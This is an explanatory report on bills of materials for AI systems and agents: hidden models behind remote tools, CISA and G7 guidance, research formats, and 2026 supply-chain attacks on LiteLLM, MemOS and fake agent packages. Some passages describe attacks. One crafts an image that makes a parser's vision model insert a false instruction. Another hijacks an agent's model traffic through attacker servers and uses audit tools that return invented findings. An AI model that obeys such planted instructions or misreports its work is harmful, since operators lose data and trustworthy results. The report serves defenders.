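*Software Transparency in SaaS Environments* (2024), which a community working group drafted for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses the example of a serious flaw in libwebp that became public in September 2023. Many programs use this library to handle WebP images. Its developers released a fix, but they couldn't see which products contained their code, so every company that used it had to check for itself.

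Suppose the contract agent's memory store, which runs on the operator's own machines, contains libwebp. If the operator has an SBOM for each of its systems, it can check in four steps:

1. A program searches the SBOMs for libwebp and finds it in the memory store's list.
2. The program compares the listed version with the versions named in the warning.
3. It follows the dependency links to find every agent that uses the memory store.
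4. The operator looks for a *security advisory* from the memory store's vendor, which may report that the product is safe because it never opens images.

The fourth step can save a lot of work because, as Ecma International's *Overview* of the SBOM format CycloneDX points out, a product that contains a flawed component often isn't affected by the flaw. The operator can use the same search when someone reports a problem with a model, but it will find only recorded models.

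### The minimum elements of July 2026

On 29 July, CISA and 17 partner organisations, most of them from other countries, replaced the 2021 US guidance with CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It lists 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as its author and date. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence and dependencies, plus a hash of its file and the method used to calculate the hash. The document also sets rules for keeping the SBOM. The guidance is not compulsory, but a buyer can ask for it in a contract.

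Under the new guidance, an SBOM should cover all components, including transitive dependencies, whereas the 2021 guidance called only for top-level ones. A vendor that stopped early would undermine the new document's purpose, even though it sets no minimum depth. CISA wants the recipient to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect it if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. If the parser vendor's SBOM left out the vision model, the operator would wrongly conclude that it was unaffected by a flaw in that model.

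The document counts AI systems and cloud services as possible components and defines a dependency as a component that another one needs in order to operate. That makes it hard for a vendor to argue that a model on another company's server isn't part of its software. The parser, for example, can't read a scan without its vision model. The translator is a harder case because it needs one of its three models, but any of them will do. On a literal reading, the vendor would have to list only the router. Listing all three models serves the rule's purpose better, because a fault in any of them could reach the operator.

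An SBOM's author should mark missing information as either *unknown* or *withheld*, depending on what the author knows. The 2021 guidance had a single category for both, which organisations found ambiguous. The parser's vendor knows its vision model but won't name it, so it should write "withheld" in its own SBOM. The operator should write "unknown" in its SBOM because it doesn't know the name. Anyone who reads only the operator's SBOM can't tell that the vendor knows the model, so the operator should add a note that the vendor refused to name it and when.

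Some formats use one value for several kinds of missing information. SPDX's *File information section* describes a licence field in which NOASSERTION can mean that the author looked for the licence but couldn't find it, never looked, or deliberately gave no information. An operator that uses this value needs to explain why in a comment.

Each new version or update should have its own SBOM. The author should also issue a revised SBOM after correcting a mistake or learning something new. For example, if the parser's vendor later names its vision model, the operator should update its record even though the parser hasn't changed.

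### Why cloud services complicate the record

CISA says the minimum elements apply to cloud services but fit them less well, because the company that writes a service and the company that runs it may share responsibility for its security, and because services change often. A vendor that releases five versions a day on 250 working days would have to send each customer 1,250 SBOMs a year. At that rate, the contract agent's three remote vendors would together send 3,750. CISA suggests that customers could instead collect snapshots through a programming interface, and leaves any extra fields for cloud services to later work.

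The 2024 working group had also found that cloud services rely on many other services, that customers can't inspect them, and that there is no accepted rule for where a service's SBOM should end. One translation vendor might list everything behind its router while another lists only its own code. A customer comparing the two might wrongly conclude that the second vendor uses fewer models.

The group proposed seven extra fields for services: function, location, communication protocol, service agreement, status page, direction of data flow and sensitivity of the data. But it judged it too early for a standard format for services behind other services. The author can't see some of those services, others depend on what the user asks for, and following every link could eventually take in the whole internet. In the meantime, CISA recommended asking about direct dependencies. An operator that followed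 this advice would record the translator but not the router. The 2026 rule on transitive dependencies goes further, but the agencies haven't yet worked out how a cloud vendor should comply.

Microsoft's model router shows how quickly such a record can go out of date. In December 2025, Microsoft listed 18 models for version 2025-11-18 and said the set was fixed for each version. By mid-November 2026, the catalogue page, Microsoft's *model-router*, listed 43 models under the same version number. Only 14 of the original 18 remained, and 29 were new. A program that compared SBOMs by version number alone would have found no change.

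InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reports that the router gained Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and lost four older models. Customers with the default settings received the new set automatically. Customers who had restricted the router to models of their choice didn't receive the new ones unless they added them.

Copying Microsoft's list into an SBOM could also overstate what a customer uses. Ten of the 43 listed models are Claude models, which Microsoft requires customers to set up separately before the router can choose them. A vendor that uses the router should record its own settings as well as the published list.

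*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memo, lets each US agency decide whether to require SBOMs by contract. Under the memo, an agency that requires one for a cloud platform should ask for an SBOM of the "runtime production environment", meaning the service as it runs. A runtime SBOM is more useful for finding models than one made from source code, which might list a router's software library but none of the models behind it.

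### The G7 elements for AI

The general minimum elements include no extra fields for AI. Instead, CISA refers readers to guidance from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries published this guidance in May 2026 in collaboration with the European Commission. It adds 50 elements for AI systems to the general ones, grouped into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | Possible use for the translator |
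|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Show who wrote the record and how components depend on each other |
| System level properties | 9 | List the router and models, where text goes and how companies use it |
| Models | 13 | Identify each of the three models |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Describe the models' training data, if their developers disclose it |
| Infrastructure | 2 | List the software and hardware needed to run the system |
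| Security properties | 4 | Link to known flaws in a model |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Record security test results and uptime |
| Total | 50 | |

A hidden model could appear in several of these elements. *System components* covers the models included in a system. *System data flow* covers the paths data takes, and its examples include the APIs of external services the system uses. *System data usage* can link to documents on logging and on whether a company uses the data to improve its models. The models cluster has separate elements for each model's name, version, producer and hash.

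The guidance doesn't specify how far to follow the data. The translator is an external service that the contract agent uses, so it clearly belongs under system data flow. The router is an external service that the translator uses, and the model providers are one step beyond the router. An operator could list only the translator and reasonably claim to have completed that element.

The G7 guidance handles derived models better than the general guidance does. Its dependency element covers a component "largely derived" from another, and its model description includes the earlier model that a developer trained further. It also allows several producers for one model, whereas CISA asks for exactly one per component. Under the G7 guidance, the record for Cursor's Composer 2 could name both Cursor and Moonshot, which made the Kimi model that Composer 2 is derived from.

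Both documents contain much less about the company that runs a model. CISA replaced the 2021 field for a component's supplier with one for its producer, because "supplier" had proved ambiguous for distributors. The change makes sense for a package, which comes from its author no matter who distributes it. But for Kimi, the producer field would list only Moonshot and omit Fireworks AI, which hosted the model for Cursor. Operators can describe the host under the G7's system data flow, but only if they know to look for one. There is also no element for the rule a router uses to pick a model.

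The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered a separate element for a system's autonomy, or how far it makes decisions by itself. The group recognised that this could help to assess the damage from a compromised system, particularly an agent, but decided against it because jurisdictions may address autonomy differently, including through safety rules. As a result, two agents with the same models could have nearly identical records even if one only drafts advice and the other can sign contracts. An operator can describe an agent's autonomy in a note, and researchers have proposed fuller records for agents.

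All 50 elements are voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes other SBOM rules that are binding. Since March 2023, companies seeking US approval for certain medical devices have had to submit an SBOM. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires one in the technical documentation for products with digital elements. Morgan Lewis expects voluntary guidance to gain practical force when customers write it into contracts and security questionnaires.

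A record can follow the required format and still contain little useful information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 SBOMs for AI, generated from models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The SBOMs were valid in form but only moderately complete, and often omitted a model's intended use, limitations or safety risks. Hugging Face models have public pages that supply some of this information. The models behind a remote tool may be undisclosed, so records of them will probably have more gaps.

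### A complete entry for the translator

Suppose the operator in the contract-review example writes an entry for the translator on 2 December 2026. The vendor has named its router and the three models the router can pick. Letters stand in for the full names a real record would need.

The operator uses CycloneDX because it has a section for external services and can show that one service depends on another. The first part of the entry describes the record itself.

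| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| SBOM author | The operator |
| Author signature | The operator's digital signature |
| Format name and version | CycloneDX 1.7 |
| Tool name and version | The operator's inventory program, version 2.1 |
| Generation context | After build |
| Timestamp | 2 December 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| SBOM version | 3 |

"After build" means the operator is describing finished software. The SBOM version is 3 because in CycloneDX the version number increases by one each time the record changes. The operator wrote version 1 before the vendor answered any questions and version 2 after learning about the router.

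The second part describes the two services using CISA's component fields, the G7 elements on data and some of the 2024 working group's fields for services.

| Field | Translator | Router |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Translator T | Router R |
| Producer | Vendor T | Company R |
| Version | 4.2 | Unknown |
| Identifier | Address of the service | Address of the service |
| Hash and algorithm | Unknown | Unknown |
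| Licence or service agreement | Proprietary, text withheld | Proprietary, text unknown |
| Location | Germany | Unknown |
| Data flow | Contract text in, translation out | Contract text in, translation out |
| Data classification | Confidential, may include personal data | Confidential, may include personal data |
| Data usage | Deletes text after 30 days, no training | Unknown |
| Depends on | Router R | One of models A, B and C |
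| Completeness of this list | Unknown | Unknown |

The vendor publishes a version number for its translator, but the router company doesn't publish one, so the operator writes "unknown" for the router's version. Both hashes are unknown because the software runs on other companies' machines and the operator has no copy to calculate them from.

The operator has the translator's service agreement but agreed to keep it confidential, so it records the text as "withheld". It records the text of the router company's agreement with the vendor as "unknown" because the operator has never seen it. If the vendor wrote this record and kept that agreement confidential, it would have to write "withheld" instead.

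The location and data usage entries for the translator come from the vendor's published policies. The vendor didn't answer the same questions about the router, and the operator shouldn't assume that the vendor's 30-day limit also applies to the router.

CycloneDX lets an author mark a list of dependencies as complete, incomplete or unknown. The operator can't call either list complete, because either company might use a model that nobody has mentioned. The operator also has no evidence that anything is missing, so "unknown" is more accurate than "incomplete".

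The third part identifies the models.

| Field | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2026-08-14 | Unknown | 1.0 |
| Identifier | Name used in requests | Name used in requests | Address of its public page |
| Producer | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
| Derived from | Unknown | Unknown | Model D, by Developer D |
| Hash and algorithm | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
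| Licence | Proprietary | Proprietary | Apache 2.0 |
| Company that runs it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Data storage and training use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The vendor gave a dated version for Model A but only a general name for Model B. That name could refer to a different model next month, so the operator shouldn't copy today's version from the developer's website. Doing so would mean guessing that the router requests that version.

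Model C is open, and its public page names the model it came from. The operator could download the weights and calculate a hash, but the copy that translates the contracts might be quantised. The operator should therefore put the public file's hash in a note and leave the main field as "unknown".

The operator has inferred that each model's developer also runs it. The minimum elements have no category for an inference, so the operator leaves the field as "unknown" and puts the inference in a note. The record also has no separate values for facts the operator observed and facts the vendor declared, so "Model A" looks equally certain either way. CycloneDX's *citations* feature records who supplied each piece of information, and the operator should use it here to name the vendor as the source for all three models.

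A full G7 record would also need the ten dataset elements. The operator can mark nearly all of them "unknown" for Models A and B, and copy whatever Developer C has published.

### Which questions the operator can answer

With this entry, the operator can name the companies that make the translator and its router, and the three models that may receive a German clause. If a warning appears about Model A, a search finds the translator, and the operator can compare the versions. A search for Model B also finds the translator, but the operator has to ask the vendor which version the translator uses. If the warning concerns an unlisted model, the operator can't rule out that the translator uses it, because the list may be incomplete.

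The operator also can't tell from an SBOM which model translated a particular clause, because the SBOM only lists the models that could have. Finding out requires a log of requests. Like OpenRouter, Microsoft returns the chosen model's name with each response, so a vendor only has to save it. Suppose the translator handled 200 clauses last month and Model C turns out to mistranslate liability caps. If the log shows that Model C handled 15 of them, a lawyer can check those 15 instead of all 200.

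An SBOM doesn't show what each company kept. The entry includes the vendor's promise to delete text after 30 days, but the operator would need deletion records or an audit to find out whether the vendor had deleted it. The operator has no such promise from the router or the providers, and filling in those fields for them would show only their policies.

An operator who keeps old versions of the record can partly answer *what changed since yesterday*. A program can compare two versions and list the differences. But each version records only what the operator knew at the time, which may differ from what the router was doing. If the router company added a fourth model last night and told nobody, the two records would match.

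Closing that gap takes information from outside the SBOM. The vendor can check the router's model list every day and send customers a new record when the list changes, even if the router's version number stays the same. In InfoQ, the cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis advises treating such a change like any other software update. That means recording which model answers each test request, comparing the results with the previous period, and keeping a way to restrict the set of models if the results get worse. The vendor is best placed to do this for the translator because only the vendor can change the router's settings.

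## Proposed bills of materials for agents and the objections to them

The official guidance doesn't specify how far an operator should trace hidden models, and it has no element for what an agent may do without human approval. Four research proposals cover agents in more detail. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds an agent's instructions and tool servers to an ordinary SBOM. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) records what an agent has permission to do. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) lists an agent's *skills*, add-ons that give it extra abilities, and the dependencies between them. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) records the information a tool server sends an agent about its tools.

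None of the four has a field for a model that a third party's tool calls.

| Record | Main fields | Who or what fills them in | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Bill of Materials (Chu) | The agent's model, hashes of its instructions and starting memory, each tool's name, version and permissions, software packages | The record's author, since there is no generator yet | 12 software tests of the format |
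| AgentRiskBOM (Dutta and Moharir) | Model and provider, tools and their side effects, credentials, memory, approval rules, logs, degree of autonomy | The record's author | 13 open-source agents, 52 risk scenarios and 33 planted changes |
| Agent Skill Bill of Materials (Bhardwaj) | Each skill's name, version, hash, permissions, dependencies, trust score and known flaws | A program that analyses the skills' files | 540 skills, but only to test the program's other functions |
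| Semantic MCP-BOM (Hao and Tan) | Tool descriptions, inputs, high-risk inputs, whether a tool reads protected data or sends data out, safety checks, logging | A testing program, which can add records of actual runs | Two versions each of three tool servers |

### What the records would show about the contract agent

Chu's record would list the document parser's name, version and permissions, but not its vision model. It can also include a hash of the tool, but for a remote tool the operator can hash only the *manifest*, the published description of what the tool does. If the vendor replaced the vision model without changing the description, the hash would stay the same.

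Customers can't calculate a hash of a closed model's weights, so Chu proposes that providers issue signed certificates tying a model's name to a particular version of the provider's service, much as a website's certificate ties its name to a cryptographic key. The parser's vendor could pass its certificate on to the operator, who would then have the provider's signed statement as well as the vendor's claim. The certificate would not prove which model answered, because the provider could run a different one at the same address. Chu has published a schema and a program that checks records against it, but has not tried the record on a working agent.

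AgentRiskBOM records an agent's degree of autonomy, which the G7 elements leave out. Its entry for the parser would list the parser's source, permissions and side effects. AgentRiskBOM can also link to other bills of materials, so the operator could attach one from the parser's vendor, but the vision model would appear only if the vendor had already named it.

Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents and checked whether the fields would alert a reviewer to each relevant type of risk. Their format, AgentRiskBOM, covered all of the risks, compared with 20.9% for an AI bill of materials and 10.5% for an ordinary SBOM. The researchers chose both the risks and the fields, so the perfect score is weak evidence for the format. Their more useful finding is that the agents scored poorly on logs and other evidence for reconstructing an incident. Even the best group, coding agents,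 averaged only 34.6 out of 100.

They also planted 33 changes in the records, such as a new tool, a missing approval step or a different model provider. Their program found every change and identified its type. But it would miss a change of model by the parser's vendor if nobody edited the record.

The Agent Skill Bill of Materials is the only one of the four built around dependencies between add-ons. If a parsing skill needs a separate skill that cleans up images, the record lists both, and a known flaw in the image skill also flags the parsing skill. A model on another company's server isn't a skill, so the record would not list it and would show, at most, that the parsing skill can use the network.

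Bhardwaj's program, SkillFortify, generates the record by reading skills' files and working out which versions are compatible. In a test on artificial examples, it detected 250 of 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 harmless ones. It found 97% of the malicious skills in two common formats but only 84% of the malicious MCP server configurations. Such a configuration may contain little more than the command that starts the server, which gives the program less to analyse and would also hide any model the server uses. None of the paper's seven experiments checked whether the bills of materials were complete.

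The Semantic MCP-BOM would copy the parser's description and record that the tool receives documents. It would mention the vision model only if the vendor's description did. Hao and Tan tested whether the record could reveal four common security mistakes in each of six server versions, 24 cases in all. It flagged all 12 real mistakes, but also nine of the 12 cases with no mistake. That gives an F1 score of 0.727, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of mistakes found. Flagging all 24 cases would have scored 0.667, so the record added little in this test. But hardening the servers reduced the number of findings from 27 to 16.

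Hao and Tan also found that a fixed description can't establish whether data passed from one tool to another, which takes a trace of an actual run. Their traces cover messages between the agent and its tool servers, so a trace of the contract agent would show a page reaching the parser but not the parser's request to its vision model. AgentFlow, which also produces a bill of materials for agents, doesn't cover such requests either.

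### How a generator fills in a record

Writing these records by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs that generate them. Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, describe one that uses version 3.0 of SPDX, a format with standard fields for models and datasets. It works in five steps:

1. The user lists the fields to fill and the sources to search for each one.
2. Small programs called *builders* collect facts from those sources. One reads MLflow, which developers use to log how they trained a model. Others read GitHub, Kaggle and Hugging Face.
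3. If the first source has no answer for a field, AIGen tries the next one.
4. A language model reads the code and documentation and writes descriptive fields, such as a summary of the training.
5. AIGen produces the SPDX file and logs any required fields that are still missing. It doesn't stop when it finds a gap.

If AIGen can't determine a licence, it enters NoAssertion, the SPDX value that doesn't show why information is missing.

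Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects. They rated 59% of the 124 generated fields as perfect and another 32% as good. Facts copied from training logs and dataset pages were consistently right. The language model sometimes invented details or lost track of long files, and the files often didn't describe a model's limitations. The test was favourable because the researchers had full access to the projects and had added the MLflow logging themselves.

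For the contract agent's parser, the generated record would depend on which company ran the generator. The model provider's generator could read the training logs. The parser vendor's generator could read the code that names the vision model, but not the provider's logs. The operator's generator could read only the settings that connect the agent to the parser. Automation makes each company's part of the record easier to produce, but the companies still have to share their parts.

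AIGen's users can add their own builders, which could help a vendor that uses other companies' models. The translator's vendor, for example, could write a builder that collects the model names its router returns and updates the record every night.

### Objections about outdated records

One objection is that a list of models can be wrong within days. At the 5% monthly replacement rate assumed earlier, a month-old list of the contract agent's seven hidden models would have a 30% chance of containing an outdated entry, compared with about 1% for a day-old list. Frequent automatic updates therefore solve most of the problem, but only if the program making them can detect the changes. For a remote tool, the vendor usually has to run that program.

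Old lists are also useful. If a warning issued in December concerns a model that the parser used in August, the operator needs the August list to know which contracts to recheck.

### Objections about secrecy

A vendor may consider its choice of model a trade secret. The translator's vendor might have spent months finding the model that handles German legal terms best, and a competitor that learned the model's name could skip that work. The vendor would lose some of its advantage but could still keep its prompts, glossary and test results secret.

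*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, discusses a similar problem with training data, whose sources many of the largest model developers treat as trade secrets. It recommends keeping the field in the standard and recording the missing answer as a "known unknown". It also suggests that customers can ask for a narrower assurance or an independent assessment instead of full details. For example, a customer could ask whether any of the translator's models comes from a banned company. This protects the vendor only if the number of such questions is limited, since five yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one model out of 32.

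Another worry is that a list helps attackers. Someone who knew which vision model the parser used could experiment on a copy until they found an image that made it insert a false instruction, then send that image to the operator as a contract. This is a real risk, especially with an open model, but secrecy is weak protection because attackers have other ways to identify a model. A developer found Cursor's base model within hours, and Wang, Xie and colleagues identified models from the behaviour of coding agents. Secrecy also harms operators, who can't tell whether a published warning applies to a model if they don't know its name. Vendors can share their lists with customers in confidence instead of publishing them.

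An AgentRiskBOM record needs more protection than a list of models does, because attackers could exploit the excessive permissions and missing approval steps it identifies. Dutta and Moharir reduce this risk by recording hashes of an agent's prompts instead of the prompts themselves, and they don't require the record to contain actual credentials.

### A complete-looking list

An incomplete record can also give readers false confidence. A record in Chu's format could contain every required field and still omit all seven of the contract agent's hidden models.

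The trust score in Bhardwaj's record shows how an omission can even make a tool look better. Each skill gets its own score between 0 and 1, based on who published it, what the analysis found, how widely people use it and its past flaws. The program then adjusts the score for the skill's dependencies:

effective score = own score × lowest score among its direct and indirect dependencies

A skill with no listed dependencies keeps its own score. Suppose the parser scores 0.8 and the service that runs its vision model would score 0.4 on the same scale. Listing the service would lower the parser's effective score to 0.32 and move it from the top of four trust levels, labelled "formally verified", to the second-lowest. Buyers who chose tools by score would therefore reward the vendor for hiding the model.

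Ordinary SBOMs can be incomplete too. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that existing generators can't produce a complete SBOM in one pass. Some facts are known mainly to the developers, and others are buried in the dependencies' own files.

The usual reply is that authors should mark what they don't know. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record every gap that matters for a decision about risk. This helps with known gaps, but authors can't mark a model they have never heard of. A buyer can allow for this by giving a low score to any remote tool whose list of dependencies might be incomplete, and by comparing the list with other evidence, such as the vendor's subprocessors. A partial list is better than none if the buyer takes these precautions, but otherwise it could be worse, because the operator might stop looking for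 missing dependencies.

### Why vendors don't volunteer these records

Vendors may see no benefit in filling in a record that mostly helps other people. Chu makes a similar argument about agent operators, who would pay for better records and controls, while users and third parties suffer much of the harm when these are missing. Chu expects regulation to be necessary, as it often has been when one group's decisions harm another.

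The history of ordinary SBOMs partly supports both sides. Friedman and Leiserson cite a tracker that listed 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations by June 2026. Companies use SBOMs too. The operator of one database of software flaws reported receiving 202 million requests in September 2022 from one SBOM tool, Dependency-Track. The tool's creator assumed that each organisation made about 250 requests a day, which implies that about 27,000 organisations used it. But Radanliev and colleagues think that most organisations using SBOMs this way are software developers checking their own products. According to Dutta and Moharir's summary, Xia, Bi and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners valued SBOMs but had difficulties with tools, trust and adoption.

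Customers have a practical reason not to ask for SBOMs. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of the known flaws in listed components can't be exploited in the finished product. At that rate, a security team that spent half an hour on each of 100 known flaws would waste 47.5 of its 50 hours. Vendors can prevent much of this wasted work by publishing security advisories.

The 95% figure may not apply to hidden models. Programs often include library functions they never use, and a fault in one of those can be harmless. But the parser sends every scanned page to its vision model, so a warning about that model is more likely to matter. Some faults would still be irrelevant, such as one that affects only Japanese handwriting when the documents are German contracts. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent figure for models.

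### What would make suppliers provide records and buyers ask for them

In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson recommend encouraging both the supply of AI bills of materials and the demand for them. Friedman led much of the US government's earlier work on SBOMs, so he writes as a supporter of the idea, but he and Leiserson acknowledge problems with each approach.

Vendors have no agreed minimum for what a bill of materials should contain. The memo criticises the G7 elements because they are voluntary and because some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. Without a common standard, a vendor has to answer a different form for each customer, much as defence contractors did after the Anthropic designation.

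The memo proposes starting with facts that suppliers can usually obtain, such as a model's name, version, identifiers and licence. It has separate fields for the model's *supplier* (the organisation or service the company got it from) and its *origin* (the organisation that created it). For Cursor's Composer 2, the base model's record could name Fireworks AI as the supplier and Moonshot as the origin.

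On the demand side, the memo proposes that contracts first require suppliers to know what is in their products, without specifying a format. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and the outside components in it. An AI supplier with such an inventory could respond to new warnings and to questions about particular components. The requirement could start immediately, but customers would have to trust an inventory they never see. The memo suggests that contract law and existing laws against false claims would deter some suppliers from lying.

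Friedman and Leiserson think that either approach could work alone, but that relying on just one would be risky. Work on a standard could drag on if nobody planned to require it, and a requirement without a standard could produce many incompatible records. They recommend that an independent nonprofit bring suppliers, buyers and governments together to agree on the minimum elements, while governments set dates for requiring them. Their model legislation allows 540 days to write the minimum elements and another 180 to add them to purchasing rules.

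An operator could adopt the memo's model contract terms now. The first requires an inventory of components "incorporated into or configured as part of" the AI system, including tools and services. The second requires the inventory to be good enough to assess new risks to anything "incorporated into or relied upon by" the system. The parser's vision model fits the second phrase more clearly than the first, so an operator concerned about hidden models should use "relied upon" in both terms.

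These terms also benefit vendors. If 200 customers ask whether a tool uses Claude, a vendor with an accurate, searchable inventory can answer them all in an afternoon. A formal record helps buyers because, if the tool uses a model that the record omits, the omission can be evidence of a breach of contract.

### A record for each call

Even an accurate bill of materials describes only a system's components. Friedman and Leiserson accept that it can't capture what the system is doing at a given moment, particularly when an agent starts up for one task, calls outside tools and then disappears.

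Chu sketches a log with an entry for every step an agent takes. Each entry records the step's order in time, hashes of the prompt and of any tool results the agent used, the type of action, whether it is reversible and who authorised it. A signature protects the entry from later changes. The entry also contains a hash of the agent's bill of materials, so an investigator can find the configuration in use at the time. But Chu's log identifies only the tool that returned a result. For the translator, the vendor would need to add the name of the model and the company that ran it.

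Radanliev and colleagues propose programs that monitor software as it runs, recording which packages it loads and any changes. These programs can work on machines the operator controls, such as the one that runs the memory store, but they can't monitor what runs on the parser vendor's server.

| Question | Bill of materials | Record of each call |
|---|---|---|
| Which models might receive our contracts if we buy this tool? | Yes, if the vendor lists them all | No, because there are no calls yet |
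| Is there a fallback model that hasn't run so far? | Yes, if the vendor lists it | No |
| Which model translated this clause? | Only the candidates | Yes, if the vendor saves the name |
| Did the model change last night? | Only after someone updates the list | Yes, once the tool has run again and if the reported name is accurate |

Storing the log would cost little. If the contract agent performed 10,000 reviews a month, with 14 hidden calls each and a kilobyte per call, the log would grow by about 140 megabytes a month. Keeping the clauses confidential is harder, because a plain hash doesn't fully protect a short clause. Someone with the log could hash the same wording with different liability caps until one matched. A hash that also depends on a secret key would prevent this.

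The operator can ask vendors for both records. It needs the list of possible models before it buys a tool, and with each result it needs the name of the model that ran. A vendor could put that name in the structured data of an MCP tool result without waiting for a new version of the protocol.

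## Responding when a component deep in the chain is compromised

Operators need their lists and logs most urgently when a component fails, because they may have only a few hours to act. In 2026 attackers compromised several packages that AI agents use, and the published accounts are detailed enough to work out a response procedure. In each case, the harmful code was on a machine the victim could search. After a breach at a hidden model's provider, operators have no such code to look for, so every step of the response changes.

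### The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026

The developers of LiteLLM, the package for sending requests to models, ran the security scanner Trivy in every build but hadn't pinned it. On 19 March, attackers made existing Trivy version labels point to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Five days later, LiteLLM's build system ran the compromised scanner, and the attackers obtained the credential for publishing LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python software. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two other causes in *Security Townhall Updates*. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials it didn't need, and those credentials were long-lived.

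The attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both stole passwords, cloud credentials and other keys. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* explains that the malicious code in the first version ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's router component, while the code in the second ran whenever any Python program started on the machine.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at the AI company FutureSearch, was one of the first people to receive LiteLLM version 1.82.8. His copy of Cursor automatically started an MCP server that the company had mostly stopped using. The server depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version, so the launcher downloaded the newest one.

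A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself endlessly. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes a computer that had 11,000 running processes and needed a forced shutdown. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer. McMahon asked Claude Code to investigate, and it first attributed the suspicious activity to itself. After further questions, it found the package and reproduced the malware's behaviour in an isolated environment. McMahon then reported the package to PyPI, which had quarantined both versions by 11:25, 46 minutes after the first appeared.

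People and automated systems downloaded the two versions about 47,000 times in those 46 minutes, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports that LiteLLM normally has about 3 million downloads a day. That averages about 96,000 in 46 minutes, so roughly half of the downloads during the attack may have been malicious. The number of victims is less certain, since one company's build system can download a package many times. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, also puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000. That is about nine times the number of downloads, so it may include pipelines that were only at risk.

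In *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), FutureSearch, a known victim of the attack, reports minimal damage and no leak of user data.

### What an SBOM would have told an affected company

A company with an SBOM for each of its systems could have searched them all for LiteLLM in minutes, as in the libwebp example, but it first had to know what to search for. FutureSearch's public warning named both versions by 12:30 UTC, less than two hours after the first release. Automatic matching needs a machine-readable advisory, and Schaumann (2026) sent one, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, to a security mailing list at 14:30 UTC the next day. A company that waited for that email would have started its search about 28 hours after the first release.

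The SBOM could also have listed the wrong version. If a company had made its SBOM on Monday and rebuilt the system during Tuesday's attack, the SBOM would still have listed the safe version. FutureSearch's launcher downloaded LiteLLM when the server started, so an SBOM made from the server's source code could have shown the package but not the version. A company that makes SBOMs only for its products would have had none for a developer's laptop.

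A match on the package's name is therefore a reason to inspect the system, whatever version the SBOM lists. The logs of automated builds show what each build installed, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the March attack includes programs that search them for the two versions.

### Three later incidents

LiteLLM suffered a second compromise in October. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally published a master key for an internal tool. Staff noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. An attacker used the key 136 days later and gained control of LiteLLM's code repositories. On 21 October the attacker released a malicious version, which stayed on PyPI for just under two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key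 allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

The Apex packages put attackers in the model supply chain. A fake investment programme for cryptocurrency companies offered founders free AI credits, a coding agent and security audits. Researchers at Elastic Security Labs, quoted in The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026), found that the agent sent its model requests through the attackers' servers. *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent still appeared to the user to be using OpenRouter. The attackers received prompts, tool results and any files the agent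 read. A second package offered 18 audit tools, all of which returned invented findings. An operator that relied on the agent's settings to identify its router would have recorded the wrong company.

The third incident affected MemOS, a memory framework for agents that does a similar job to the contract agent's memory store. Attackers published malicious versions on npm and PyPI on 23 September, starting at 02:23 UTC according to *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026). The malware stole credentials. *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the npm version also received the user's prompt each time the agent searched its memory. Victims therefore had to treat their prompts as exposed too. The malware could spread to other packages, but 林 reports that nobody had seen it do so.

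### What pinning can and can't prevent

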